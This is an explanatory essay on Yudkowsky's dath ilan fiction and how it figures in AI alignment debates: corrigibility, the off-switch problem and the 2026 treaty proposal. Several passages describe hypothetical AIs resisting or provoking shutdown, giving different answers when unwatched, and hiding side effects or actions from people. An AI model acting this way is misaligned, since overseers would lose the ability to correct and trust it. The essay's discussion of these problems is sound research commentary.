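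Another reader thought that open markets could handle the danger without any secrecy, which would require the public to know what AGI is. Someone who expects the world to end can bet on it by taking payment first, since they couldn't collect afterwards. Suppose Bob gives Alice $50,000 today, and Alice must give him $200,000 if the world still exists in five years. Leaving interest aside, the bet favours Alice if the chance of survival is below 25% and Bob if it is above. Bob also runs the risk that Alice, who expects no future, won't save enough to pay him. Many such bets would produce a public forecast, and further markets could estimate how each proposed law would change it.

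### Keeping two million people quiet

Several readers doubted that dath ilan could keep such a secret, and one asked why it would want to. Its people are supposed to be unusually good at seeing a bad outcome coming and agreeing to avoid it. That talent would be more useful if everyone knew AGI was possible and dangerous. One reply is that reckless people would learn from an open ban what to try, while secrecy leaves fewer people to watch. But Governance has already built surveillance on an unheard-of scale, which should also help it enforce an open ban.

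Secrecy would be hard at this scale. If "smart people" means the top 1% of a billion, a fifth of them is two million. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know what they were making, yet Soviet spies still got the design.

Two million people could vanish into dath ilan's Quiet Cities, which Keltham says are for the 5% of the population who can't be happy working in Civilization. That would be 50 million people, so two million more would barely change the total. But a study of who burns out would reveal the difference, because the ablest people would seem to burn out at about five times the normal rate. Dath ilani are fond of statistics, so someone would probably run such a study.

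The secret project's spending would be harder to hide. As a small boy, Keltham demanded to know what Governance did with his share of the world's land rents, and adults promptly gave him an illustrated children's edition of the accounts. Many children ask for the same thing. Governance must either disguise the project's cost in accounts it gives to anyone who asks, or pay for the project some other way.

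Slow chips are easier to explain. Dath ilan has one government, so nobody can point to another country with faster computers, and the history screen hides how quickly computers used to improve. An engineer who sees almost no progress from one decade to the next may assume this is normal. Physics is the weak point, because the engineer could calculate that a smaller circuit would run faster and ask why nobody makes one.

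Another objection is that it's unclear where the caution should end. One reader recalled a paper about a fault that NASA missed. To catch it, engineers would have had to examine every other issue of the same or higher priority. A Civilization that wants to stop dangers it hasn't yet imagined faces the same problem on a larger scale, and may end up slowing research of every kind.

### Hiding all of history

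Ozy Brennan's comic fan fiction *dark ilan* addresses the oddest part of the policy. Its hero, Vellam, is a former cheese inspector of average intelligence who worked out for himself that AGI was possible. He now lives in the secret AI laboratory, the Basement of the World, where one in ten residents got in by working out the same thing. In Brennan's version, ordinary dath ilani already have self-driving cars, computer vision and programs that trade in prediction markets, and Vellam thinks these reveal far more about thinking machines than ancient history could.

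Vellam tells a Keeper that the history screen makes no sense. She answers that the real infohazard is how fast computers improve, which any history of computing would reveal. He replies that this is a reason to hide a century or two before the invention of the computer, but not to hide human evolution. He adds that the faster computers developed, the less history anyone would need to hide. When she brings up engineered plagues and nanotechnology, he asks whether those arrived at the same time as writing.

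The Keeper could have made a better case for hiding all of history. If only the last two centuries were missing, everyone would know roughly when the secret began and could guess what had changed by comparing the last surviving records with the present. Hiding everything prevents that comparison. Still, losing all memory of how societies go wrong is an enormous sacrifice to conceal one invention.

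Vellam wins the argument partly because Keepers in the story swear never to lie. They may still mislead people with true statements, so he goes back over the conversation and notices that the Keeper has questioned his evidence and assumptions but never told him he is wrong. If the same oath bound the Keepers in Yudkowsky's own stories, anyone persistent enough could learn a lot from what they declined to deny.

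The Keeper finally explains that superintelligences already exist. The universe is full of them, most do not share human goals, and people throughout history have made bargains with them for power or revenge. One ran a country for two hundred years. The Keepers hid all of history because they could think of no other way to hide the evidence. AGI is the smaller infohazard, safe enough to use to test the character of possible recruits. The Keeper then snaps her fingers, a flame appears in her hand, and she tells Vellam that he will study magic.

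Brennan thus makes the screen reasonable by giving dath ilan a secret that really is as old as civilization, which also makes Keltham's guess in Project Lawful that his world once had gods nearly right.

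## How dath ilan has been used in arguments about AI alignment

Yudkowsky has also used dath ilan in arguments about real AI, and other alignment researchers have taken technical ideas and lessons in reasoning from the stories. Reasoning that readers can check for themselves works just as well without the story, but claims about how dath ilani behave are based only on Yudkowsky's imagination.

### The population of other dath ilani

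Yudkowsky appeals to dath ilan directly in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the log of an online conversation he had in November 2021 with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher much less pessimistic than he was. Yudkowsky argued that a future language model that predicted scientific writing very well would have to do science internally, and that people do science by pursuing goals: they invent hypotheses, look for places where these fail, and change them. Shah asked why human scientists, who also reason this way, don't try to take over the world to do the best possible science.

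Yudkowsky offered four answers and called them all dumb. The first was that clever people are not far enough ahead of other people to have the option. The second was that most scientists could not have invented science themselves, and that Francis Bacon, who did, wanted to take over the world with it. The third was that groups with better engineering did conquer large parts of the world. For the fourth, he used himself as an example. He said that anyone smart enough starts trying to use science and engineering to take over the whole reachable future, and that he is typical of people that smart. He looks odd to Shah, he said, only "because you're not seeing the population of other dath ilani".

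The last answer is a reply to an obvious statistical complaint. One ambitious man is weak evidence about what intelligence does to people, since he may be unusual in other ways, and a whole world of people like him would be much better evidence. But Yudkowsky made up that world, so the sample is still one man. Dath ilan doesn't even fit the claim very well. The narrator of the 2014 confession was average there and reports no ambition to take over anything, Thellim is a matchmaker, and Keltham wants money and 144 children. If most people with Yudkowsky's abilities lead ordinary lives at home, something besides ability must explain his ambition. (He could answer that dath ilan's Civilization pursues the ambition on everyone's behalf.)

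Shah objected on different grounds, arguing that Yudkowsky wants to change the future for his own reasons and uses science as a means, so his case doesn't show that doing science makes anyone want power. Yudkowsky's reply, which doesn't depend on dath ilan, was that a model might also predict well for the sake of some other goal, and start giving different answers once it suspected that nobody would check them.

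Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares sometimes talk like visitors to Earth even when they don't mention dath ilan. Yudkowsky calls himself a time traveler from a world where the early hopes for alignment failed and everybody died. Soares describes corrigibility as a way of "surviving your civilization's inability to do the job right on the first try".

One reader complained that lines like these change people's minds in an invalid way, because they sound like testimony from someone who has seen the disaster. The reader knew Yudkowsky was joking and still had to make an effort not to be swayed. The reader also objected that the dath ilani can't be evidence for the theory of intelligence Yudkowsky was defending, because they are products of that theory, but granted that Yudkowsky had labeled his own argument a bad one.

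### Why an off switch is hard

The fiction's main contribution to technical discussion has been on corrigibility. Yudkowsky, who says he invented the concept, told Shah that it covers whatever would keep a system from wanting to kill you "after you didn't build it exactly right". MIRI's researchers had hoped to show that corrigibility only appears to conflict with pursuing goals efficiently, but Soares says they failed.

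Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being shut down by its makers. It then has a reason to stop them from shutting it down. If they instead make being shut down worth 12 to it, it has a reason to provoke them into doing so.

An AI's designers might try to make it indifferent to shutdown by raising its score afterward to what it would have had if it had kept running. But then the AI would accept a bet in which it gains 1 point if it keeps running and loses 1,000 if it is shut down, because the adjustment would cancel the loss. Soares mentions both an AI that bets at absurd odds and an AI that tries to get itself shut down.

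### Safeguards for an emergency

A passage in the story Project Lawful describes what dath ilan would do without a full solution to alignment. According to *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, dath ilan has plans for a limited AI with as many safeguards as its people have thought of. Its secret project normally has all the time it needs, and dath ilan would build the limited AI only in an emergency when it didn't.

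Before publishing the passage, Yudkowsky used his post *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) to challenge LessWrong readers to write a better one. A "tag" in glowfic is an author's next reply in a thread. He wanted principles at about the level of "myopia", and he had listed others for Shah, including low impact, mild optimization and conservatism.

**Low impact** means doing the task while changing as little else as possible. The machine designs the filter but doesn't take over the factory that will make it. Engineers could train for this by penalizing side effects, though Yudkowsky warns that a very powerful system might then send out microscopic machines to hide its effects from people.

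**Mild optimization** means stopping when the result is good enough. If the engineers ask for a filter that removes 99% of the lead, the machine doesn't take over every computer it can reach to remove 99.999%. Yudkowsky suggests altering the program's search procedure so that it doesn't search as hard as its computing power allows.

**Conservatism** means staying close to what is familiar. The machine chooses a known material over an exotic one that seems slightly better in theory. Engineers could also monitor the numbers inside its neural network and raise an alarm when those numbers leave the range seen in training.

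Myopia means caring only about the immediate job. A myopic machine wouldn't hold back a good idea today so that it could be more useful, and therefore more powerful, in next year's project.

None of these principles gives the machine the same goals as its makers. They limit the damage if its goals differ, and an engineer would use several at once in the hope that they don't all fail together. Yudkowsky told Shah that he could produce a great many "shallow ideas" like these but didn't think they could save the world, and dath ilan likewise keeps them for emergencies.

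### How researchers answered

Yudkowsky had written his version, a little over 2,000 words, in one afternoon and planned to spend at most an hour or two polishing it. His challenge therefore implied a criticism of the field. He had already made that criticism openly to Shah, saying he had thought of far more ideas of this kind than everyone else in alignment had published.

Several people took up the challenge. One suggested small, fast watchdog programs outside the AI that would react as soon as it behaved unlike anything seen in training. Another pointed out that such lists are meant for a machine's designers, and that some of the principles would be dangerous as goals for the machine itself. For example, engineers who value low impact will build a modest machine, but a machine that tries to maximize its own low-impact score has a reason to hide what it does or to stop other people from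 changing anything.

One researcher thought a list of properties missed the main idea. Suppose a cleaner breaks a valuable vase. The owner may be satisfied if the cleaner admits it, or hides it so well that the owner never finds out, but would react badly to a clumsy cover-up. Honesty and skilled deception are therefore two separate ways to earn approval, with poorly rated behavior between them. On this view, corrigibility may be one natural kind of behavior that training could produce and preserve. Yudkowsky instead expects the abilities an AI learns in safe situations to carry over to dangerous ones, but not its corrigibility.

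The passage soon circulated separately from the story. David Udell, a LessWrong writer, posted it as "Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility". Someone later shared it as "Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan", and one reader asked for a note saying that Yudkowsky had written it. A November 2023 survey of alignment research also linked to Yudkowsky's challenge.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a more recent technical paper, covers some of the same topics. It gives an AI five values: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having a low impact, and finishing a bounded task. The values are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in one round of a game about whether a person should switch it off, even when the players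 can see only part of the situation.

Yudkowsky was also interested in low impact and bounded tasks, but researchers were studying low impact before he wrote the passage, so the overlap doesn't suggest that Nayebi borrowed from it. Nayebi's result describes how an agent with the right values would behave, whereas Soares thinks the hard part is getting a powerful system to have any particular values in the first place.

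### Lessons without the plot

*Insights from Dath Ilan* (Udell, 2022) collects ten posts for people who want the lessons of Project Lawful without reading it. Some posts quote excerpts with little comment, and others analyze them. Two concern corrigibility, and the rest cover subjects such as probability, trade, the rule of law and advice for entrepreneurs. The post on stopgap corrigibility scored highest, at 23 points.

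Keltham's memory of learning about property is a good example of the story's teaching style. His teachers ask him to imagine educated people on an empty plain. Nobody will sow a field if others can eat the crop, so everyone agrees to treat the crop as belonging to whoever grew it. Ownership is a useful shared pretense, and contracts and companies are refinements of it.

Eventually the free land runs out. If people can claim a field just by working it, they will rush to scratch furrows in as many as they can reach. Young Keltham thinks any result of voluntary trading is fair, until a teacher asks him to suppose that a woman called Elzbeth has traded her way to owning all the land in the world. The teacher asks why children born afterwards should respect her claim when they would get nothing in return. Keltham stomps around for a while and then gives in. His teachers prefer a system in which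 people rent land at a price set by bidding and everyone born owns a share of the system.

Readers can test each step of this argument. They might object, for example, that the children should respect Elzbeth's claim because they will want others to respect their own savings later. Whether the argument survives that objection does not depend on dath ilan existing. The story adds a stubborn pupil who makes the teacher justify each conclusion.

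The alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, couldn't engage with many of the interesting claims in the dath ilan stories, partly because of their style. He found a page about dath ilan's history the most useful part. His main conclusion was that Yudkowsky seemed to believe very deeply that real intelligence, coordination and ethics are imperfect approximations of ideals that mathematics could define. Ngo warned that fiction is an unreliable guide to its author's beliefs. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's nonfiction supported the same conclusion and that the stories had helped it sink in.

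If Ngo is right, this belief explains much of Yudkowsky's confidence about AI. Someone who thinks there is one ideal form of goal-directed reasoning will expect every powerful AI to approach it, whatever its makers intended. In the 2021 debate, Ngo doubted that this ideal was defined well enough to support predictions, and he asked Yudkowsky for some advance predictions. The debate moved him about 15% closer to Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard coordination would be. He thought the most productive next step was to "inhabit" Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to derive its conclusions afresh. The stories are one way to do that.

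### Can an invented world be evidence?

One LessWrong commenter said that Yudkowsky's appeals to dath ilan were among the most problematic things he does. An author can make a fictional world differ from ours in almost any way, so its lessons often won't apply to ours, and an author careful enough to avoid this problem could study real history instead. The commenter was replying to someone who thought Yudkowsky used "a fictional utopia of fictional geniuses who agree that you're an idiot" to lower his opponents' status. An opponent can't easily answer such an appeal, because only Yudkowsky can say what a dath ilani would think.

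In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky himself had objected to generalizing from fictional evidence. People who heard him talk about AI kept bringing up films such as *The Terminator*. They reasoned from the films as if the events had actually happened, though they didn't believe the films were prophecies.

The objection can be put in terms of probability. Evidence should make someone more confident in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Yudkowsky would write dath ilan's secrecy as a success, whether or not such secrecy could work in reality. Its success in the story then multiplies the odds that it could work by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds stay the same. One reader made the same point, saying that you learn almost nothing beyond the idea itself from hearing that it worked in a story.

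Detail can provide some evidence that a design is good, because readers can check it for mistakes. Suppose careful readers would find a serious flaw in a bad design 50% of the time, and would wrongly think they had found one in a good design 10% of the time. If they find no flaw, the odds that the design is good rise by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), so a reader who started at 50% should move to about 64%. This increase comes entirely from the readers' checking, since dath ilan's happy ending is not evidence that the design is good.

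Defenders of the stories mostly don't present them as proof. One guessed that Yudkowsky wanted to give people something to imagine besides what popular films offer. The reader who had collected the AI passages compared them to an answer to the question of what plausible world solves alignment. Yudkowsky's answer would be that no plausible world does unless he is wrong about the problem, but that he can describe an implausible one where he is right and people solve it anyway. This reader thought the useful point was that people could probably solve alignment if they had unlimited ability to coordinate. After hearing the objections, the reader found the exercise less useful than before.

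On this view, dath ilan's response to AGI illustrates what Yudkowsky means by competence. The example makes his complaint about Earth more specific, so others can dispute it more precisely. They can deny that Earth needs to go as far as dath ilan, or that doing so would be enough.

### What Yudkowsky wants Earth to do

Yudkowsky published another April Fools' Day post, about AI, in 2022. It announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or try very hard to, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. His later policy proposals are serious in form. *The Problem* (2025), which he wrote with Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares and others, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. He wants a worldwide shutdown and, according to The Decoder's *If anyone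 builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, thinks the law should treat all AI companies the same, though he considers some better than others.

Yudkowsky makes his fullest case for a treaty in the essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He never mentions dath ilan in it, and his proposal resembles the fictional policy in some ways but differs sharply in others.

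| | Dath ilan in the later fiction | Yudkowsky's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Public knowledge** | Most people never hear of AGI | Open argument about the danger |
| **Who decides** | One world government, in secret | Separate countries, by treaty |
| **What they restrict** | Computing and several other technologies | Specialized AI chips, kept in a limited number of supervised datacenters |
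| **How they enforce it** | Unprecedented electronic surveillance | International supervision, with military force as a last resort |

Both policies depend on stopping everyone. Yudkowsky points out that a datacenter in Iceland could produce a superintelligence that kills people everywhere else. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the victims, and if one executive stopped, the company would find another. He therefore argues against violence by individuals, because he thinks it could not stop AI and would discredit the people trying to stop it. One reader thought he underrated local efforts, since closing a leading laboratory might gain months to negotiate a treaty.

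The treaty would do for countries what the fine did for the two developers in the earlier example. It can work only if each country believes that the others will enforce it. Yudkowsky therefore wants governments to say in advance that they would destroy an illegal datacenter with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, even one in a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea. He wants this force to be predictable, so that anyone can avoid it by obeying the law.

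Force is predictable only where institutions work, as dath ilan's do by design. A Russian reader answered that some governments write laws that everyone will inevitably break, so they can punish anyone they like. Yudkowsky himself limits his description to a "high-functioning ideal state". But he denies that a ban needs a worldwide tyranny, citing nuclear weapons, whose spread countries slowed for decades without one.

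Another reader used the same history to question the timing. Countries agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and the Cuban Missile Crisis had nearly led to war. Dath ilan's Representatives acted before any disaster because they trusted the Keeper who warned them. Earth has no one with that standing, so Yudkowsky has to persuade governments and the public by argument, which he can't do while keeping the danger secret.

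When Shah asked Yudkowsky for a story that included a method of building a superintelligence, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't suggest anything that might work unless it was already very obvious.
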